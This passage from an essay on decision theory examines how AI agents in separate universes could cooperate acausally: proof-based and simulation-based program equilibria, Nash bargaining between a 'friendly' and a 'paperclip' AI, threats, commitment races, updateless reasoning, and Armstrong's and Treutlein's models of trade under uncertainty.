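3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" is provable, then by the first two steps "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove everything in step 3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

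The proof of Löb's theorem uses self-reference. Suppose the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S. One can then construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". If L is provable, the system can prove both L and the fact that L is provable. From these it can prove S, so S is true. So if L is provable, S is true, which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out this argument too, so L is provable, and S follows.

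The proof fails at the first step against a program that always defects. A FairBot would still cooperate if it could prove that its opponent cooperates, but this opponent defects whatever can be proved. FairBot searches for such a proof, finds none because the statement is false, and defects, so both players get 1.

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot easily finds a proof and cooperates, although it could have scored 4 instead of 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a flaw. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't, so one could describe it as a player that always cooperates. Even so, nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay it. Their second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect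 against a program that always defects, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate. To find the second proof, it has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't rule out that FairBot would find a proof that a defector cooperates.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axioms. One could assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other that it isn't, as long as they share enough weaker axioms to carry out the proof above. This makes it more plausible that an AI built by aliens could cooperate in this way, since its makers may not have chosen the same foundations for mathematics.

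No one could run the original FairBot, because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that two FairBots that stop searching at some limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low, both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since verified results of this kind in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

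They also settled what happens when a FairBot with limited proofs meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns one program into the other. In the proof system they specify, the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect and get 4, while the more trusting program cooperates and gets nothing. So it matters a great deal whether an agent trusts an opponent about which it can prove nothing.

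LaVictoire and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They answer "no, not yet", because their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the computations might be impossibly long. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) add in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

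### Programs that simulate each other

An agent that can't prove what its opponent's program will do may still be able to run that program. It could simulate how the opponent would play against it, then copy that move. But if both players do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever moves.

In Oesterheld's 2019 solution, a program cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs play, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last. The program at the deepest level cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real players, who both cooperate. If ε is 1 per cent, each player starts a chain of 99 simulations on average.

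This program does slightly worse than FairBot against one that always defects, because it still cooperates with probability ε. With ε at 1 per cent, it averages 0.99 and the defector averages 1.03. In general, a defector averages 1 + 3ε against it and a cooperator gets 3, so defecting gives the higher payoff if ε is above 2/3.

| Program | Against a rewritten version of itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
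|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Simulator with ε = 1% | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |

Designers who have never met might choose different methods. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that a FairBot and a simulator cooperate with each other. The simulator either cooperates outright or copies the FairBot's choice, so it cooperates if the FairBot does. The FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulator will. Together these facts imply that if the simulator's cooperation is provable, the simulator cooperates. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is therefore provable, so both cooperate. Because the simulator occasionally cooperates even with a defector, PrudentBot must first be modified to accept a proof that its opponent defects with high probability against a defector. The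 copy-checker remains incompatible with all of them.

Simulation is harder with more players. With three, each program simulates two others, so every simulation starts 2(1 − ε) more on average, and the average number of simulations grows without limit if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation there will be. Each program passes a later part of the sequence to its simulations, so they have fewer levels left and the process ends. With this shared randomness, simulators can support any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimum in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without it, they can't support all the payoffs he showed to be possible, though a similar result still holds for additive games. Agents in different universes have no shared source of randomness,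 but the game between the two AIs is additive.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the agents watch a simulation together instead of each running its own. If there were only one simulation, agents who had just watched it would know that they were real and that their choice could no longer influence what the other saw, so they would defect. The simulated agents therefore need to watch a simulation too, as do the agents inside that one, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the simulation device has a 1 per cent chance of not starting a simulation each time. Every agent then has to consider that it may be inside a simulation that somebody else is watching.

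Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. An agent who defects has a 1 per cent chance of being real and getting 4. Otherwise, it is simulated, the agents watching will defect, and the real payoff will be 1. The average payoff from defecting is therefore 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, so agents who meet only once can cooperate for the same reasons as people who keep meeting. These agents can also extort each other in the same ways, for example by insisting on being allowed to defect whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten.

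### Knowing only how similar the other is

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each agent learns only one number, a noisy measure of how differently the two agents decide whether to cooperate. Each agent cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold its designer chose. The number is the difference between the two agents' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3. Suppose one designer lowers hers to 0.9. The agents now differ by 0.1, so her agent cooperates only if the random amount is at most 0.8, and defects 20 per cent of the time. The other agent still has a threshold of 1, but it also sees the difference and defects 10 per cent of the time. Her agent gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, for a payoff of 2.9. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium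 as long as the other's cooperation is worth at least twice what an agent gives up by cooperating. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, as are two with any other shared threshold between 0 and 1.

The paper includes a folk theorem showing that a single number can support every outcome that full access to the code can. But the proof uses a measure that is 0 if the opponent has exactly the intended policy and 1 if it has any other, so the agents are in effect checking for copies again. A second theorem assumes a more natural measure, which requires, among other conditions, that nothing looks more similar to an agent than its copy. In a symmetric and additive game, the best equilibrium is then unique and gives both players the same payoff. This rules out unequal deals, which full transparency allows.

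Agents don't easily learn to cooperate in this way. In experiments, when policies started out random and each learned to do as well as possible against the other, they generally ended up defecting. Policies that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues study a more general kind of partial knowledge, in which each program receives a set of probabilities for what its opponent's program might be. One of their programs adds up the probabilities of the candidates that provably cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is high enough. Unlike FairBot, it can lose to a defector, because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs it counted. In their experiments, agents cooperated more when they knew more about each other.

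### Deriving a mind from another universe

Two AIs in different universes can't exchange code or test each other, and nobody can tell them how similar they are. Each has to work out what the other is like from general knowledge. It could start from the laws of physics and work out where life can arise, what kinds of intelligence evolution tends to produce, what those creatures value, and what AIs they build. The laws are probably the same if the other AI is in a distant part of the same space, but if it is in an entirely separate world, the laws would have to be guessed too.

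The counterpart has to be able to derive the AI in the same way, or its choice can't depend on the AI's. Suppose each derivation takes five steps, each AI has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the trade. One derivation then succeeds with probability 0.33, and both succeed with probability 0.11. The other's cooperation would have to be worth more than nine times what an AI gives up, instead of the three times that would be enough if only one derivation had to succeed. Common kinds of mind are easier to derive than unusual ones, so an AI with strange origins or strange values may have few partners, even if it understands other agents well.

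How much an AI has to derive about another depends on the method it uses. A copy-checker would need every character of the other's code, and a simulator would need a program it could run. The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies only on the fact that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch proved his result for any two programs with this property, whatever else they contain, provided that they can search through long enough proofs. A friendly AI might therefore not need to know exactly how the paperclip AI works. It might be enough to know that the paperclip AI has this property and has worked out that the friendly AI has it too.

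Andrew Critch has since argued that, for this reason, simulation is the wrong way to think about trade between distant civilisations. In the usual account, one civilisation simulates another, which simulates the first in return, and they reach a deal somewhere in the nested simulations. Critch thinks each would need far less computation to write out an argument about the other. Unlike a nested simulation, which needs something to stop it, a nested argument can end by itself.

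He prefers an even simpler tool than Löb's theorem, Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that both parties cooperate, and suppose that each will cooperate if it can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". The argument takes six short steps:

1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, x is true" is also true.
2. So if x is provable, "if x is provable, x is true" is provable too.
3. Both parties cooperate if that last statement is provable, because they have resolved to.
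4. So if x is provable, x is true.
5. The first four steps are a proof of this, so it is provable.
6. By step 3, both parties cooperate.

No step requires a sentence that refers to itself, and neither party has to run the other.

Critch is right that an argument can cover a whole class of minds at once, while a simulation covers one mind at a time and may have to include much of the world around it. But the regress is not in itself a serious problem. With the AIs' payoffs, ε could be as high as 1/2, and each player would then start only one simulation on average. Proofs can also be hard to find, since the search may take impossibly long or, as with a large neural network, fail. Arguments have the clearest advantage when the other mind is simple or well organised enough to reason about without running it.

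Both methods face a more basic objection. A FairBot reads its opponent's code, so its proof is about the program it is playing against. An AI that has derived a description of its counterpart from physics and evolution can prove only that a mind fitting that description would cooperate. It cannot check whether such a mind exists, or whether that mind acquired an exception for one-shot dilemmas shortly before the decision.

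Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this objection precise. Suppose that each player can always switch to a program that makes whatever move the player wants, without changing what the other player observes. Then, unless the players randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Players in different universes seem to be in this position. The paperclip AI's beliefs about the friendly AI are based on physics and evolution, so they stay the same whatever code the friendly AI's designer writes.

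The theorem assumes, as definitions of equilibrium normally do, that one player's program stays fixed while the other considers switching programs. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption when Dai applied it to the two designers. A detailed enough derivation of a designer would include her reasoning about whether to cheat, so the other AI could in principle anticipate any exception she adds for a reason.

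That reply works only if the paperclip AI can derive a great deal about the friendly AI. If it can work out only that evolved creatures tend to build AIs, and that some share of those AIs cooperate conditionally, then it knows about a population, and the friendly AI is still an unknown opponent. To know the friendly AI as a specific counterpart, the paperclip AI has to follow the particular reasoning that decides whether the friendly AI cooperates. The friendly AI also needs grounds for thinking that the paperclip AI does this.

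## Settling the terms of a deal without talking

Suppose the friendly AI and the paperclip AI have each worked out how the other decides, and each will keep its side of a deal if the other will. They still have to settle on the same deal without discussing it.

This is why Nesov doubted in 2009 that two TDT agents would automatically cooperate. If they can randomise, the prisoner's dilemma has many efficient outcomes, in which neither player can get more unless the other gets less. If the friendly AI cooperates with probability a and the paperclip AI with probability b, the friendly AI's expected payoff is 1 − a + 3b and the paperclip AI's is 1 − b + 3a. Every outcome in which at least one of them is certain to cooperate is efficient. For example, if the friendly AI always cooperates and the paperclip AI cooperates half the time, both do better than under mutual defection, but the paperclip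 AI gains far more.

Nesov said that he didn't know how to solve the bargaining problem and saw no good reason to expect the solution to be pure cooperation, but he didn't claim that both agents would defect. Hofstadter's argument for superrational players answers his doubt in this game, because the two AIs are in identical positions. But this answer depends on symmetric payoffs, and two AIs in different universes are unlikely to have the same resources or value them the same way.

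### A deal between unequal parties

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example that fits the two AIs well. Suppose the paperclip AI controls 10 units of resources and the friendly AI controls 5. Each unit either AI spends on paperclips adds 1 to the paperclip AI's payoff. The friendly AI's goals have diminishing returns within each universe, so spending x units on them in one universe adds √(2x) to its payoff. Without a deal, each AI spends everything on its own goal, so the paperclip AI gets 10 and the friendly AI gets √10, or about 3.16.

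Both AIs can do better because the first units spent on the friendly AI's goals in the paperclip AI's universe achieve much more than the last units the friendly AI spends in its own. In an efficient deal, the AIs spend the same amount, s, on the friendly AI's goals in each universe. If they spent more in one universe than the other, evening out the spending would help the friendly AI without reducing the number of paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore gets 15 − 2s and the friendly AI gets 2√(2s). Both gain if s is between 1.25 and 2.5.

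| Units spent on the friendly AI's goals in each universe | Paperclip AI gets | Friendly AI gets | Product of their gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.50 | 3.16 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 12.00 | 3.46 | 0.60 |
| 1.85 | 11.30 | 3.85 | 0.89 |
| 2.00 | 11.00 | 4.00 | 0.84 |
| 2.25 | 10.50 | 4.24 | 0.54 |
| 2.50 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 0 |

The paperclip AI prefers the deals at the top of the table and the friendly AI those at the bottom. The **Nash bargaining solution**, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here, s is about 1.85, so the paperclip AI spends about 1.85 of its 10 units on the friendly AI's goals, and the friendly AI spends about 3.15 of its 5 units on paperclips. The friendly AI gives up more but still gains, because even a little spending in the other universe is worth a lot to it.

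Treutlein thinks this solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. It is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- Nobody ends up worse off than without a deal.
- The deal is efficient.
- The deal doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff.
- The deal doesn't depend on which party is labelled first.
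- If some deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

The condition about units matters a lot here because the two AIs have no common measure of value. If they aimed for equal gains instead, s would be about 2.05 with the payoffs above. But if the friendly AI measured its payoff in units a tenth as large, making all its numbers ten times higher, s would be about 1.43. The friendly AI would get a much worse deal even though nothing about the universes had changed. The Nash solution is the same whichever units it uses.

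Models of ordinary bargaining also support the Nash solution. In the best-known model, two people take turns making offers, with some chance after each rejection that the talks break down. As that chance approaches zero, the deal they reach approaches the Nash solution. Agents in different universes can't exchange offers, but they could each work out what deal they would reach if they did.

Other rules stand out too, which weakens this argument. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could gain, which puts s at about 2.02. Treutlein rejects it partly because its conditions look contrived when there are more than two parties. He also found more than ten times as many papers about the Nash solution as about this one, though he admits that this may be because Nash was famous and published first. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts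 at Commitment* models bargainers who face a penalty for backing down from their demands. When the penalty is very large, they reach the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in a fixed ratio.

Even the condition about labels is disputable. Without it, a party's gain can count for more in the product if that party contributes more to the deal. If the AIs weighted their gains by their resources, the paperclip AI's gain would count twice as much as the friendly AI's, and s would fall to about 1.65. Treutlein himself thinks that contributions should probably affect what is fair.

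Another approach is for both AIs to maximise the same weighted sum of their payoffs. Treutlein proves that when payoffs are additive, the AIs will generally miss an efficient outcome if they use different weights. In this example, both would maximise the paperclip AI's payoff plus w times the friendly AI's, so choosing a deal means choosing w. The Nash solution corresponds to a w of about 1.92, and both AIs gain if w is between 1.58 and 2.24.

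Oesterheld suggested setting the weights by rescaling the agents' payoffs so that they vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. Treutlein shows that this can leave someone worse off. In his example, one player can give up 1 to give the other 3, while the other can do nothing useful in return. Their payoffs already vary equally, so under this rule the first player makes the gift and gets nothing back. An agent has no reason to join a deal that makes it worse off, so it seems better to choose a deal that benefits both and then work out the weights.

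If the AIs choose different rules, the effect depends on how they respond to the mismatch. Suppose each carries out its part of its favourite deal. The paperclip AI spends 1.25 units on the friendly AI's goals, while the friendly AI spends 2.5 units on its own goals and 2.5 on paperclips. The paperclip AI then gets 11.25 and the friendly AI gets 3.82, which is still better for both than no deal. If each will cooperate only on its own terms, there is no deal, and they get 10 and 3.16. But if an AI accepts any terms, its counterpart has a reason to choose the terms that suit itself best.

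### Beliefs that support almost any deal

Which of these deals count as rational depends on the kind of equilibrium used. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own choice while the others' choices stay the same. In an additive game, this means every agent spends everything on its own goals. Treutlein therefore uses **dependency equilibria**, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced for players whose choices are linked.

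A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about what all the players will do together. Under these beliefs, every act a player might choose is at least as good for that player as any alternative, where each act is judged by what it implies about the others, as in EDT. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two AIs, suppose both believe they will both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Each AI then expects 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so cooperating is better. As ε shrinks to zero, these beliefs approach certainty that both will cooperate, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The small ε is needed because an AI that gave its own defection zero probability couldn't use these beliefs to predict what the other would do if it defected.

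Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to agents who bargain over continuous amounts and may be uncertain about one another. It shows that any deal is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every agent at least as much as the no-deal equilibrium. The proof constructs beliefs that make the deal worth keeping:

1. Give almost all the probability to everyone carrying out the deal.
2. Give the rest to cases in which an agent does something else and the others act as they would without a deal.
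3. An agent that considers departing from the deal must then expect the others to abandon it too.
4. The most it could get in that case is its no-deal payoff, which is no better than the deal, so it keeps to the deal.

This works for every deal in the table. If both AIs believe that any departure from s = 1.25 goes with a collapse of the deal, both have reason to choose 1.25, and the same is true of 2.5. It also works for wasteful outcomes, such as the mismatched one that gave them 11.25 and 3.82, and for the lopsided outcomes that worried Nesov. Having no deal is also an equilibrium. The theorem shows that agents with the right beliefs can cooperate, but it barely narrows down which deal they will choose.

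It also doesn't explain where the beliefs come from. If each AI thinks its choice is independent of the other's, the only dependency equilibrium is the one without a deal. The definition requires all players to have the same beliefs about how their choices are linked, which Treutlein considers too strong an assumption unless they play repeatedly or simulate each other.

The agents' beliefs may not even be settled before they choose. If the friendly AI insists on s = 2.5, the result it should expect depends on how the paperclip AI responds to agents that insist on that value, and the paperclip AI faces the same question about the friendly AI. Treutlein concludes that an agent can't neatly separate forming its beliefs from making its choice. In a comment on a draft, Max Daniel gave this as one reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans.

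### What happens without a deal

The Nash solution depends on what the parties would get without a deal, so each has an incentive to make that outcome worse for the other. Suppose that without a deal, the paperclip AI would spend 1 unit on something the friendly AI abhors, lowering the friendly AI's payoff by 1. The no-deal payoffs would then fall from 10 and 3.16 to 9 and 2.16. In the new Nash solution, s is about 1.66. The paperclip AI gets 11.68 instead of 11.30 without having to carry out the threat, and the friendly AI gets 3.64 instead of 3.85.

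Nash studied this possibility in 1953. In his version, both parties choose what they would do without a deal, knowing that their choices will determine the bargain. Treutlein gives an example in which this leaves one player worse off than if nobody had bargained. If both players pursue their own interests, each gets 3. But one of them can make a move that lowers its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 6. When that move sets the no-deal point, the player making the threat gets 4.75 and its victim gets 2.5. Treutlein proves that such an outcome can be a dependency equilibrium. The victim accepts it because it believes that if it refuses, the other player carries out the threat.

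Treutlein argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion and shouldn't measure their gains from a starting point that someone else chose in order to threaten them. An agent that would never give in gives others no reason to threaten it. In ECL, agents make neither explicit threats nor explicit offers, so the reasons for thinking that imagined bargaining matters may also apply to imagined threats.

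To refuse threats, an agent has to be able to tell them apart from ordinary refusals to trade. Two agents can reasonably do this by comparing what each does with what it would do if the other didn't exist. The paperclip AI would make paperclips anyway, so spending all its resources on them isn't a threat. Doing something just because the friendly AI abhors it would be a threat, since the paperclip AI would otherwise have no reason to do it.

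This test is less useful when there are more parties. Treutlein imagines three players who get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own goals. The first two can cooperate and get 8 each, but the third then gets only 5, because it had benefited from what they did separately. No deal gives the first two 8 each and the third 15, so if the third insists on at least 15, the others do better to leave it out. They would do so to gain from their own deal, not to threaten the third player. Treutlein suggests that a player's no-deal payoff should instead be the most it could get if the others made the efficient deals among themselves that were worst for it. When payoffs are additive, this ensures that there is some agreement that no group would do better by leaving.

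### Racing to commit

An AI can also try to get better terms by committing to reject anything worse. Suppose the paperclip AI could commit to accepting only s = 1.3, and the friendly AI to accepting only s = 2.4. An AI that stays flexible accepts the other's demand if there is one, and otherwise agrees to the Nash solution. The paperclip AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Friendly AI stays flexible | Friendly AI insists on 2.4 |
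|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip AI stays flexible** | 11.30, 3.85 | 10.20, 4.38 |
| **Paperclip AI insists on 1.3** | 12.40, 3.22 | 10.00, 3.16 |

This is a game of chicken. Each AI wants to insist if the other will give way, but if both insist, they lose the deal. If their choices are independent, the paperclip AI does better by insisting unless the friendly AI is at least 85 per cent likely to insist too. The friendly AI does better by insisting unless the paperclip AI is about 90 per cent likely to do so. If they insisted with exactly these probabilities, neither could gain by changing its strategy, and the deal would fall through about three times in four.

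Daniel Kokotajlo describes the danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. An agent has a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible, which amounts to making many commitments at once. But no real agent can foresee everything its commitments imply, so before committing it has to decide how long to think about game theory and what other programs will do. Acausal bargaining makes the problem worse because others may base their decisions on predictions of the agent's thoughts.

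When AIs in different universes race to commit, the winner is the one whose commitment the other takes as fixed when it decides, regardless of which acts earlier in time. If the friendly AI studies the paperclip AI in detail and finds that it will accept only s = 1.3, the friendly AI's best response is to agree, for a gain of 0.06. But if the paperclip AI can predict that the friendly AI will look and then give way, it has a reason to make that demand. Dai has warned that an AI could weaken its bargaining position in this way just by simulating another agent for too long. Studying an unknown opponent closely enough to identify it can therefore also make an agent easier to exploit.

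A logical correlation between the AIs would help. If both use the same reasoning to decide whether to insist, they will either both insist or both stay flexible, and they do better if both stay flexible. But an AI that could decide by reasoning its counterpart doesn't share would gain by insisting, much like the designers who build rare defectors. Two AIs may reason alike about whether to cooperate but differently about what to demand.

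*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* takes its optimism from a simple defence, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

That 2025 essay proposed that an agent should commit to a fair demand before it simulates its counterpart, so that it learns of any unfair demand too late to give way. In April 2025, its author found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An agent facing a rock with an ultimatum written on it still does better by yielding, so it has reason to make an exception for rocks, which gives its counterpart a reason to become one. The author still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from ruining the whole deal.

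### A deal that depends on not knowing

Committing early also has an advantage, because some deals appeal only to agents that don't yet know certain facts. Dai gives an extreme example in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An agent wakes up as a paperclip maximiser, and Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Omega has therefore made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put the agent in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put a staple maximiser in control. The agent calculates the digit and confirms that it is odd.

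A staple maximiser now asks the agent to hand over the universe. It argues that the agent, before learning the digit, would have wanted a deal in which whichever of them got control would give the universe to the other. That deal offered an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. Dai asks whether the agent should keep a deal it never made but would have made before it knew the digit.

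On the updateless view, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned a logical fact, even after it learns that fact. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* illustrates this with a version of the coin-toss game in which a predictor asks for $100 on tails, but with a digit of pi in place of the coin. Suppose an AI can't yet calculate the digit and has to write a program that will face the request later. Writing a program that pays if asked is like accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An AI that considers both equally likely should accept, so it should write a program that pays even when the program has a proof that the digit is odd. If a good agent does what it would have committed itself to do, it should also pay when it had no chance to commit.

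The main objection is that the world in which the digit is even could never have existed. An ordinary coin might have landed the other way, and if history branches, both outcomes may be real. A commenter on Dai's problem argued that agents trying to coordinate can use any knowledge they share, and both maximisers can work out the digit. They therefore know that only one of these worlds is possible and that the staple maximiser has nothing to offer. On this view, the paperclip maximiser would be giving up 10¹⁰ real paperclips for a trade with an agent in an impossible world.

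The disagreement is about how much weight the agent should still give to that world. Call the weight w, and suppose the staple maximiser there would hand over control if and only if the agent does so here. Handing over control is then worth w × 10²⁰ and keeping it is worth (1 − w) × 10¹⁰, so the agent should hand it over if w is more than about one in ten billion. An updateless agent keeps w at 1/2, its value before the calculation, while an agent that updates sets it to zero.

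Updateless agents also need to decide which facts to ignore. Dai asks what deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known the first digit of pi, or even that 1 + 1 = 2. One suggestion is to use what the AI's programmer knew when writing the code, so that the AI keeps treating the millionth digit of pi as uncertain if the programmer did. But two AIs whose programmers knew different things might then disagree about which deals they would have made. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suspected that an updateless AI would need a built-in set of probabilities for mathematical statements, which would reflect how much its creator happened to care about each impossible world.

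The answer may be easier if many agents face similar games with different digits. About half of all such digits are even, so agents that always hand over control would do much better on average. Their partners would then be real agents in other universes, and they wouldn't need to care about impossible ones. The commenter who had defended keeping control objected that this changes the problem, which concerns only one digit. But the commenter was also troubled that learning the digit made a profitable deal impossible, whether it was even or odd, and admitted to being confused after changing sides more than once.

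The updateless argument is convincing for an agent that doesn't yet know the digit and can still choose what kind of agent to be. It is less convincing for one that already knows the digit, because the argument assumes that a good agent always does what it would have committed to beforehand, which is the point in dispute.

Dai gives the example of two people building an AI together. They could agree now on how much weight it should give to each of their goals, but they don't yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it can serve either of them, so the weights will probably look wrong later. They could instead give the AI both sets of goals and let it apply a bargaining solution once it knows more. But suppose one person's goals will turn out to take far fewer resources to serve, and each has an even chance of being that person. They might both agree today to favour whichever goals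 take fewer resources, but once they know whose goals those are, the other person would have nothing to gain from agreeing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar case against always waiting until people have had time to learn and reflect. Some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out, so people who want those deals have to make them early.

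## Bargaining when nobody knows who exists

In the last section's examples, each AI knew that the other existed, what it wanted and how much it controlled. An AI that can learn about other universes only by reasoning is unlikely to know all this. It may work out exactly how a paperclip AI would decide but not know whether one exists. It then knows more than an agent facing an unknown opponent, but it still has only a probability distribution over the agents it might be bargaining with.

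### Agents in separate rooms

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simple model of this situation. There are N rooms, representing universes, and each has some probability of containing an agent. The agents never meet, may not know how many rooms there are, and may be unsure what the others want. Each can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of its payoff to raise another agent's. Armstrong assumes that N is finite and that agents who trade gain equally. He also sets aside deals that an agent would have made before it knew its own values, like the one the staple maximiser proposed. If agents honoured such deals with everyone who might have existed, they would all maximise the same joint payoff.

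Suppose there are two rooms, and that helping gets harder the more an agent has already helped. Raising the other agent's payoff by x lowers the helper's own payoff by x²/2, so the first bit of help takes almost nothing from the helper. If both agents certainly exist and their decisions are linked, each gains x and loses x²/2. They do best with x = 1, when each has a net gain of 1/2.

Now suppose each agent assigns only probability e to the other's existence. An agent still loses x²/2 by making its gift, but it expects only ex in return. Its expected gain, ex − x²/2, is highest when x = e, where it equals e²/2. If e is 1/2, each agent gives half as much as before and gains 1/8, a quarter of the original amount. If e is 1/10, it gains 1/200.

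Armstrong calls this a **double decrease**. The other agent is less likely to exist, and an agent that accounts for this gives less, so the gain falls with the square of the probability. Giving less is still the right response, because agents that kept giving 1 each would expect to lose from the trade whenever e was below 1/2.

In the all-or-nothing game between the two AIs, cooperating even with an exact copy was worthwhile only if the copy's probability of existing was above 1/3. There is no such threshold here because an agent gives up almost nothing by making a small enough gift, so the trade shrinks as e falls but never quite disappears.

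More rooms mean more possible partners. If helping one agent doesn't make it harder to help another, an agent with n possible partners gains ne²/2, where e is the chance that each partner exists. With 10,000 possible partners that each have a 1 per cent chance of existing, it gains 1/2, the same as with one partner that certainly exists. About 100 of the 10,000 will exist, and 100 partners that were certain to exist would bring a gain of 50. Uncertainty therefore greatly reduces the gain, but a large enough number of possible partners can make up for it.

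When one act helps several agents at once, losing a partner causes a double decrease in an agent's gains, even if that partner was certain to exist. Fewer partners help the agent, and each remaining partner helps it less. Suppose each agent can raise the payoffs of all n partners by x each by giving up x²/2 of its own payoff. Each agent does best if all choose x = n, which gives each a gain of n²/2. An agent with two partners therefore gains 2, but if one drops out, it gains only 1/2.

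### Why unusual agents attract little trade

An agent in one room has no way to show the others that it exists, so they use general knowledge, such as how often life arises and what it tends to want, to decide how much to give it. If they think agents like it are very rare, they will give it almost nothing, however certain it is of its own existence.

Suppose the friendly AI is 90 per cent sure that the paperclip AI exists, but the paperclip AI gives the friendly AI only a 10 per cent chance of existing. Both know these figures, and they settle the terms with the Nash bargaining solution. The friendly AI raises the paperclip AI's payoff by about 0.43, and the paperclip AI, if it exists, raises the friendly AI's by about 0.21. The friendly AI's expected gain is 0.09, compared with about 0.4 if each had been 90 per cent sure of the other. So an agent's gain depends on how sure others are that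 it exists, as well as on how sure it is that they do.

Like the TDT agent that wondered how common TDT was, an agent can take its own existence as evidence that its kind is fairly common. But only agents of its own kind have this evidence, and they already share its values, so they have little to trade with it.

An agent nobody could have predicted also has less reason to give. Armstrong imagines that all humans want the same thing and appoint one person to decide how to use their resources. By coincidence, that person's reasoning has no connection with how other humans reason. Agents elsewhere base their treatment of humanity on what humans are generally like, so this person can keep everything for humanity without making them any less generous. As with Dai's secret defector, this works only if it is rare. If humanity deliberately appointed such a person, agents elsewhere could have predicted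 it.

Armstrong concludes that if every agent is unusual enough and their values differ enough, there may be no acausal trade. He also allows that there could be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway.

### What an agent can expect from everyone else

Treutlein gives a more general model for ECL. Each player has a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances, and it knows its own type but not anybody else's. Payoffs are additive, and players of the same type do the same thing. A player of type t can then expect

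EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) Σ P(s | t) · u(s, t),

where the sum runs over every type s, including t itself. The terms are:

- u(t, t), the payoff the player provides for itself in its own universe;
- n − 1, the number of other players;
- P(s | t), the probability that any one of them is of type s, according to a player of type t;
- u(s, t), the payoff that a player of type s provides for a player of type t.

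To find out whether a deal is worthwhile, let Δ(s, t) be the change in u(s, t) when everyone moves from pursuing their own goals to carrying out the deal. Players of type t gain, or at least don't lose, if

Δ(t, t) + (n − 1) Σ P(s | t) · Δ(s, t) ≥ 0.

The first term is normally negative because the player spends less on its own goals. The sum includes another loss, because other players of type t also spend less on those goals. The gains come from whatever players of other types now provide. Treutlein shows that a deal can be a dependency equilibrium if it meets this condition for every type.

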